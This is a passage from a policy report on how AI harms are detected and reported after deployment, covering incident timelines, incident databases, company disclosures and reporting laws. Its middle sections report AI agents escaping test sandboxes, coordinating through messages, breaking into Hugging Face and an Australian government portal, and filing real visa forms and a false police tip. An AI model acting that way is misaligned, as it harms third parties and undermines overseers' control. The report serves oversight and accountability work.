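One person may appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The estimates are also fragile because when real cases are rare, even a low error rate can produce a large share of the flags, which is also why most flags for rare misuse are false. If the software that looked for suicidal planning wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false cases a week, two thirds of the 1.2 million. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure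 because they are so rare, and that its figures might change considerably as its methods improved.

The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. To find out whether the chatbot makes them better or worse, researchers would have to follow people over time or compare similar people who use it differently. Even so, a small rate of bad replies in these conversations would affect many people.

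Clinicians who graded the model's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so it is uncertain what counts as a bad reply. OpenAI's own measurements showed that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80% across these areas.

If the October 2025 rate still held, 1.8 million of ChatGPT's current 1.2 billion weekly users would show signs of suicidal planning each week. The models and the users have both changed enough since then that the rate is only a rough guide.

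It's hard to say when this harm began, so nobody can properly calculate how long it took to detect. The public got these estimates almost three years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. OpenAI could probably have produced some of them sooner, because in March 2025 it had published research with the MIT Media Lab that used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional reliance in millions of conversations.

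### Misuse in public and in private

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to use Grok, the model built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit pictures that other people had posted. Users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the edited pictures, some of which showed children, in the same public threads.

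Women found out when they read the replies to their own photographs. On 2 January 2026, Reuters reported that it had counted 102 such requests in ten minutes, and that Grok had fully carried out at least 21 of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two totals cover different periods and kinds of image, but both average well over 100,000 a day.

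X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped all users on X from using Grok to edit real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tried Grok and got sexualised images from 45 of 55 prompts, even when they said the person in the photograph had not consented.

Monitoring had little to add here, since anyone with an account could see the abuse. Campaigners had also warned xAI in August 2025 that its image tools invited this kind of use. The delay came after the abuse was known and lasted about 11 days, counting from 29 December to the first restriction. Because the requests and results were public, outsiders could also count them, which they could not have done if users had made the same pictures in a private app.

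The cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was almost invisible by comparison. A group that the company believed with high confidence was backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions.

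Anthropic itself noticed this in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It told the public on 13 November. A victim might have spotted the intruder, but only Anthropic had the conversations showing that an AI model carried out most of the intrusion.

Anthropic's announcement gives the date the company detected the campaign but not the date it began, so outsiders can't tell whether detection took days or months. Some security researchers also complained that the announcement left out the technical traces other organisations would need to search for the same intruders. The case is good evidence that a developer can catch a serious operation in its own traffic, but it is only weak evidence of how reliably developers do so.

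### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had acted on other people's systems without being told to. Although the main cases all arose in testing, training or internal use, the systems affected were real.

The most serious harm began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had set up the test so that agents running the models could not reach the internet, but they reached it anyway. From 10 July they worked their way into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. An internal research model drove most of the activity, but agents running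 GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also copied some private data into a public dataset. All of the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the breach as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

Hugging Face found the intruder first. It stopped the activity and disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own models. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company announced its role on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fairly describes the alert, but OpenAI also acknowledged in the statement that Hugging Face had already begun containing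 the breach by the time the two teams spoke.

OpenAI noticed the break-in nine days after it began, but the trouble had started well before that. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another on 12 May and reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before the alert. One internal team saw some of this in late May. When a piece of internal software failed on 4 July under heavy use by the agents, staff opened a security investigation, fixed the faults they knew of and restarted the tests. The leaders of that investigation did not know about the messages. As with the flags in the Raine complaint, the company had information that the people who needed it did not receive.

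After the breach, OpenAI searched its old records for similar behaviour, using monitoring software it had since improved. By 28 July it had found that its models had entered accounts on four other services during the same incident. In the search, it also found an older case in Australia, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

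Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

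OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. News of the email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, so the government caused some of the delay. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

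In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published five days later, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and said it should have handled its response better. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, OpenAI also conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. That seems right, because an agency can start fixing a weakness in its portal long before anyone has worked out why an AI agent exploited it.

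*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that it sent one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The department had processed none of the applications, and an official said that its systems had remained secure.

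In a separate test on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might know something about a case. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Hoefer adds that Anthropic had detected the tip in late September, and that the police criticised how long the company took to find and report it.

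Anthropic made these cases public on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes their real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic had reported in July and September. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. On the evidence so far, "minimal" is a reasonable description, but luck and a spam filter helped limit the impact, and a more plausible tip might have led a detective to visit someone's home.

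Anthropic had also been searching its old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during security tests. In one of them, a model attacked a real company's website. Anthropic notified the parties affected. Incidents this rare are very hard to find, because software that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would have produced about 480 false alarms. A search also finds mainly what its designers thought to look for. The May visa application was not among the four incidents, perhaps because filling in a web form doesn't look much like an attack.

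Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Why incidents in testing matter for monitoring

One could reasonably object that these are failures of testing and have little to do with monitoring released models. In the test behind the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and some tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An ordinary customer's agent seldom has so much computing power and so little chance of success. The test is therefore a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in public use.

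Other conditions were more ordinary. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for nine months when it sent the tip, and customers' agents often fill in web forms. Customers also give their agents tasks that the agents can't complete. ABC News quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours in its October report were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

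The cases suggest that models don't always behave better when they think they are in a test. In the robot simulations discussed earlier, models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence of this. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may be less careful, so the effect of suspecting a test probably depends on what the model thinks is at stake.

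The best reason to count these incidents is that OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly ideal conditions for detecting theirs. They had the transcripts and no customer's privacy to protect, yet they still took between nine days and several months. When the agent belongs to a customer, a cloud host may hold the records, or there may be none, and the people affected may be unable to help. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their files but did not know that an AI model had written it.

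### How long each case took

The table counts from the first known harmful event unless otherwise noted. The visa applications have ranges because the published accounts give only the month the model sent them.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time to detection | Time until those affected knew | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-agreeable GPT-4o | Users | Up to 3 days | Users saw it themselves | Up to 3 days |
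| Distress among ChatGPT users | Families and reporters, possibly after automated flags | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly 3 years from ChatGPT's launch to OpenAI's estimates |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | People in the pictures and other users of X | Hours or days | Often at once | A few days |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Anthropic | Unknown | Within about 10 days of detection | About 2 months after detection |
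| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | At most 6 days; 9 days for OpenAI | At most 6 days; 11 days to learn the source | 6 days; 11 days to learn the source |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | At most 54 days | 84 days | 96 days |
| Visa application, May | Anthropic | About 4–5 months | 130–160 days | 131–161 days |
| Visa applications, August | Anthropic | About 3–9 weeks | 38–68 days | 39–69 days |
| False police tip | Anthropic | About 10 weeks | 81 days | 83 days |

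Outsiders took about a week or less to notice the harms they could see. The incidents that showed up only in a developer's records took weeks or months to find, though the espionage campaign may be an exception.

The delays also had different causes. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for at least 29 days before it wrote to the agency, so a strict deadline for notifying victims could have saved nearly a month. In Philadelphia, most of the 81 days passed before Anthropic discovered the incident. A deadline that starts at discovery would have saved about two weeks at most, and only a faster search could have saved the rest.

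These cases can't show how common such harms are. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent agent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies whose systems the agents had breached. An incident won't appear in a table like this one unless one of them notices it and chooses to publish it. Less visible harms, such as bad medical advice that a patient follows at home, are especially likely to be missing.

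Ranking the companies by number of rows would also be a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI have several each partly because they searched hundreds of millions of records or more and published what they found. A developer that never searched would have fewer rows. For the same reason, the cluster of disclosures in September and October 2026 doesn't show that agents had suddenly become worse. OpenAI found the June breach because it had learned from the July breach what to look for.

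The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because it can include only incidents that someone has already found. If an agent sent a false form in August 2026 and its developer takes a year to discover it, that 12-month delay won't appear in any figures until August 2027.

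## What can people outside the companies find out?

People outside the AI companies depend mostly on the news, and the best-known public databases of AI incidents are largely collections of news stories. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID and labels them in more detail.

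### How the databases work

Volunteers send articles to the AIID, and human editors decide what belongs there. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its 5,866 submissions. (Some of these researchers work on the AIID or the MIT tracker themselves.)

AIM is much more automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the incidents and the hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

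The AIID count in the table comes from a copy of the database that *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) used to study company filings. The AIM count comes from the OECD's website.

| | AIID | AIM | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | News stories grouped by event | The AIID |
| What it includes | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Events in which AI led to certain harms, and hazards | Whatever the AIID accepts |
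| Who codes it | Human editors | Language models | Language models, by cause, type of harm, severity and risk level under EU law |
| Count | 1,597 incidents (27 July 2026) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | No separate count |

AIM's total is nearly twelve times the AIID's, but the OECD hasn't necessarily found twelve times as much harm. AIM processes articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up story a month later may become a new incident. It also includes general articles about a trend. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

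A different problem with the AIID is that one entry can cover harm to one person or to thousands. The same search there found 12 entries for 2025, and a language model estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Most of that total came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether a failure that recurs, or that harms many people, is one incident or many.

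The MIT tracker inherits the AIID's gaps. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page classes 51% of the incidents as intentional and lists deepfake video as the most common purpose of the systems involved. These findings cover only incidents that volunteers noticed and submitted. A deepfake of a politician is usually more newsworthy than a slightly wrong benefits calculation.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising risk

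Using AIID figures, Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME* that reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD's AIM listed about 14,557 incidents and hazards in late April 2026, up 30% in less than seven months.

A count like this mixes up three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

Reports of harm can triple even as a product becomes safer to use. This happens if people use it three times as much, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and reporters cover twice as large a share of the harm. The OECD notes on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is only weak evidence against reading the rise in reports as a rise in danger, because AI news also includes product launches and share prices.

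Editors' work also affects the count. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026), who writes its roundups, explains that some came from working through older reporting. The batch included a cluster from Kosovo. Plotting incidents by the date they entered the database might make it look as if AI harm there had suddenly increased.

Most harm never reaches a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that have to happen first: someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and tell someone who reports it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half of the cases passed each step, only one in 64 would reach the database.

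The chance that an incident gets into a database also varies greatly with the kind of harm. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car will probably be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a single event that anyone can report. All its accounts came through adult intermediaries or institutions, such as journalists or regulators, rather than directly from children. Technical incidents are also easy to miss because databases built on news favour emotive stories with measurable harm, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out.

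Researchers can correct for some of this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that adjusts for late reports and uses Google search trends to track public attention. For example, if 60% of reports normally arrive within three months, 30 reports after three months suggest an eventual total of about 50. This works only if new incidents are reported about as slowly as old ones were. It also can't count kinds of harm that nobody reports.

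### Comparing one year with the next

Mengesha and colleagues propose giving up on the overall count and asking narrower questions. Each question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, then sorts the result into one of four categories:

- **Escalating:** harm per exposure is rising, and exposure is steady or rising.
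- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per exposure is steady or falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per exposure is steady or rising.
- **Receding:** harm per exposure is falling, and exposure is steady or falling.

Analysts use official figures where they exist. Otherwise they combine partial sources or ask experts, and if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analysts decline to answer. They also give each estimate an uncertainty factor *u*, so that the true value should have a 95% probability of lying between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate times *u*. A computer draws many possible values from these ranges and counts how often each category comes up. Draws with a nearly flat trend count as unclassifiable.

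Comparing two periods cancels out stable biases. If a database always captures 2% of cases, a doubling in its records still reflects a doubling in harm. But a burst of press interest in the second year would spoil the comparison.

The researchers tried the method on several American and international questions. Two of them gave usable answers for 2024 and 2025:

| | Exposure | Harm | Harm per exposure | Result |
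|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm, US | 4 million to 12 million conversations | 2.4 million to 4 million bad replies | 60% to 33% | Mitigating (59% of the weight) |
| Self-driving cars, US | 57 million to 187 million miles | 537 to 1,021 crashes | About 9 to about 5 per million miles | Mitigating (91% of the weight) |

In both cases, total harm grew while each use became safer, so the raw count alone would have been misleading. The result for cars is fairly reliable because companies have to report these crashes to the US road-safety regulator, although the 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation.

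The chatbot result is much weaker than it looks. The researchers had no independent data on how chatbots answer suicidal users. They applied OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning to every major chatbot, then multiplied by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so 60% probably overstates how often ordinary replies were bad. The finding that each conversation became safer mostly restates OpenAI's finding that its newer models did better on those tests. It may well be true, but outsiders haven't confirmed it.

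The researchers could not classify two other questions, about AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and about deepfake scams. Attackers don't publish their attempts, and nobody records how many breaches involved AI. In the breach data the researchers used, cases at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 while cases in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Changes in who contributed data may explain the fall.

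Declining to answer seems right here, and it shows regulators which data to collect. But the researchers acknowledge that the method can't discover new harms, because the analyst has to name a harm before counting it.

### Asking the people affected

People harmed by an AI product may notice problems that analysts did not think to count. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose systems that collect reports of people's experiences with a specific AI product and look for patterns in them. They knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

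Anyone the product affects could file a report, including people who never used it. For a chatbot this might include users' relatives, and for a loan algorithm it would include rejected applicants. A report could be a chat transcript, a free-text complaint or just a few facts about the person.

The organisation that collects the reports could be the developer, a customer or an outsider. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them quiet. An outsider such as a charity can't fix anything, but it can go to the press or to court. A customer, such as a hospital that buys an AI system for writing up appointments, can complain to the supplier and change how its own staff use the system. Researchers studying one hospital network grouped clinicians' comments on such a system by topic to find recurring errors that might affect patients'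 safety.

**Telling a pattern from noise.** *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a statistical method for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The method only requires reports to record which groups a person belongs to.

Suppose 20% of a bank's loan applicants live in one district. If the algorithm treated everyone alike and everyone was equally likely to complain, about 20% of complaints would come from that district. People there might complain more readily, so the organisers decide that any share up to 30% could have an innocent explanation.

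They need a sequential test, which stays valid however often they check. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every week would add another chance of a false alarm each time. A simple sequential test starts with a score of 1 and compares two possible values for the district's true share of complaints, 45% and 30%. Each complaint from the district multiplies the score by 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, and each complaint from elsewhere multiplies it by 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79. If the true share is 30% or less, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true share is 45%, the score will reach 20 after roughly 60 complaints.

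The test assumes that complaints arrive independently, so a coordinated campaign could trigger it. It also requires the organisers to know that 20% of applicants live in the district, which perhaps only the bank knows. Choosing 30% is a judgement. If people in the district are three times as likely to complain as other applicants, the test will find discrimination even if there is none.

**Acting on a pattern.** Dai and colleagues want organisers to decide in advance what result would lead to action, such as withdrawing an update or starting a lawsuit. They contrast this with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Customers get answers, and academics have found patterns in the complaints, but the researchers knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from those patterns.

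Pooled reports have had mixed success elsewhere. FairFare, a project that collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

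People may also not bother to report, or not know that they can. But even informal reports can contain early signs of trouble. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, which found that posts about therapy and companionship became substantially more common after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted this change almost as it happened, well over a year before OpenAI published its estimates of distress among users. They couldn't have told from the posts how common such use was, or whether it did any harm.

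### What the companies disclose

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 review by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, looked at four kinds of information that developers could document: how people use their models, the wider effects on things like jobs and energy use, incidents and rule violations, and user feedback. It found that developers gather some of this information but generally don't share it, even in aggregate. Companies had feedback forms, for example, but seldom published summaries of the responses. Academics, journalists and civil society groups did much of the work on social effects.

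The review found especially little evidence that anyone tracked the use of open-weight models. It singled out Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude as an early example to build on. OpenAI's figures on distress and Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers have improved things a little since then, but in both cases the company chose what to release.

Pratt and Tanjaya blame the lack of agreed standards, which lets each company shift responsibility to another. They also blame weak incentives, since a company that publishes its failures risks lawsuits and helps its competitors.

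**Securities filings.** Companies have less choice about what they tell investors, because US law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether AI incidents appear in their securities filings. They started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

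| Strongest disclosure within 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The incidents that companies did identify tended to be expensive or to involve a court case. Zillow, a property website, reported charges of about $304 million when it closed a home-buying business that relied on an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs at Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a specific disclosure.

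The general language was often not very relevant. It covered both the incident's technology and its type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

The exact numbers are a little uncertain. When the researchers rechecked their borderline cases, the count of specific disclosures rose from four to five. They also read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents without using search terms and found nothing they had missed, though this is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. The overall result hardly changed when they extended the search window from 12 months to 24.

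The study shows that an investor who reads only the filings would learn almost nothing about which AI systems had failed. It doesn't show that companies broke the law, since a chatbot's false answer may matter a great deal to the person it defames without mattering to Alphabet's shareholders.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample. It combined the AIID, AIM and a third database into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to company filings from before and after the event. For half of these, the company had never mentioned that type of risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

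Companies now warn about more types of risk. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But across all years, filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, and only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The researchers think this is because no single victim of disinformation has much of a claim against the company. They can't rule out from their data that companies faced costs from these harms and failed to disclose them.

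Both studies leave out unlisted companies, which is a large gap because OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US securities regulator define which AI incidents are material, drawing on its 2023 rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents. That would make the filings more useful to investors, but they would probably still omit harms that cost a company nothing.

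**Evidence of regulatory duties.** *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines whether real incidents trigger the monitoring and reporting that rules call for. It covers 480 AIID incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding deliberate misuse, and uses automated keyword searches to compare the reports with parts of the EU AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

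Researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act describes in 77.1% of the incidents. Organisations withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of cases, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Their own monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents, or 5%.

These figures support only limited conclusions. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, so nobody could have broken it in 2020. A news story about a wrongful arrest may not mention the software's monitoring even if it had some. For the data-protection law, 92.2% of the relevant incidents had too little public evidence to judge. The 5% figure also doesn't show how often companies catch problems themselves, because problems they fix quietly never reach the AIID.

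The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell from public sources whether anyone was monitoring a system that failed. It also reports that 87.5% of the incidents detected internally showed at least partial compliance with the Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. Much of that difference results from the study's method, because the researchers used the way an incident was detected as one of their signs of compliance.

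### Open models and agents

All this is harder when no single company sees how people use a model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argues that New York's new AI law has the wrong focus. The law covers developers whose models took a lot of money and computing power to train. An agent built on a smaller open-weight model could fall outside the law and still do serious damage.

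Matias and Zhang's main example is a demonstration from June 2026, in which researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They find this more worrying than OpenAI's escaped agents. A demonstration is weaker evidence of present harm than a real break-in, but their concern about detection is reasonable, because OpenAI had logs of what its agents did and there might be no logs of the worm.

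They recommend judging risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can control. Reports should come from the whole supply chain, which would include the companies that host open models and the businesses that build agents on them. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for results, can give them an incentive to mislead investigators. If so, investigators can't rely on an agent's own account of what happened and will need records that it couldn't alter.

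Reporting would mean paperwork for thousands of small firms that have never had a safety team. Several firms might also report the same event, which would make the counting problem worse unless the reports shared an identifier. Matias and Zhang want cheaper reporting infrastructure and common standards for this reason.

### Better access, and what it costs

Pratt and Tanjaya recommend giving academics and civil society groups access to companies' data, perhaps with a safe harbour. A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a candid report, or not to use it fully, against the person who makes it. Access would help most with denominators that outsiders lack, such as the number of conversations a chatbot has about medication. But conversations are private, and removing names isn't always enough to protect users' privacy. Sharing aggregate figures is safer, but researchers then have to trust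 the company's definitions and can't check individual cases.

Flaw-reporting channels need less private data. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives out dangerous doses could send the developer the prompt and the reply, and some companies already pay for reports of certain flaws. Dai and colleagues object that these programmes usually treat each report as a separate bug to fix, so a company can resolve a hundred reports without noticing that they all concern elderly patients. Someone also has to read every report, including mistaken and malicious ones. An outside group would need steady funding to do this, and several projects that collected users' data about algorithms have shut down or changed hands.

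Sidhu and colleagues want a standard reporting template, and they point out that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near-misses. A template would make reports easier to compare, but it would mean more work for the person filling it in.

Some groups want the US government to run a national database of AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has called for one that companies could report to. It could include incidents that never made the news, which would fix the worst weakness of the AIID and AIM. But companies would have to be willing to report, and Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law already gives some of them a reason not to.

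## What must be reported, to whom and how fast?

The EU and California already require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires such reports. The table shows the law as of December 2026. It includes older laws on investors and personal data because they can also apply to an AI incident.

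| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (delayed) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | No | Set by member states |
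| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Anonymised summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities | New York: annual report by an oversight office | New York: $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
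| US securities rules | Listed companies | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it matters | Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes | Varies |
| EU data-protection law | Organisations responsible for personal data | Personal data breach | 72 hours | Data-protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high | Not routinely | €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher |

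These deadlines start only once a company knows of an incident or decides that it qualifies. The AI laws require companies to report to a public authority, but not to the victim. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital's database, the developer could report it to the EU on time without telling the hospital.

### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, adds that the European Commission has published a template for incident reports and that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

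An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition. If a chatbot tells a nurse the wrong dose and the nurse gives it to a patient, the incident can count even though a person made the final decision. But the definition requires actual harm, so it excludes near-misses, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

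The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, replaces the vague "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The count starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. The 5-day category is odd because the Act's own list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches.

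Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

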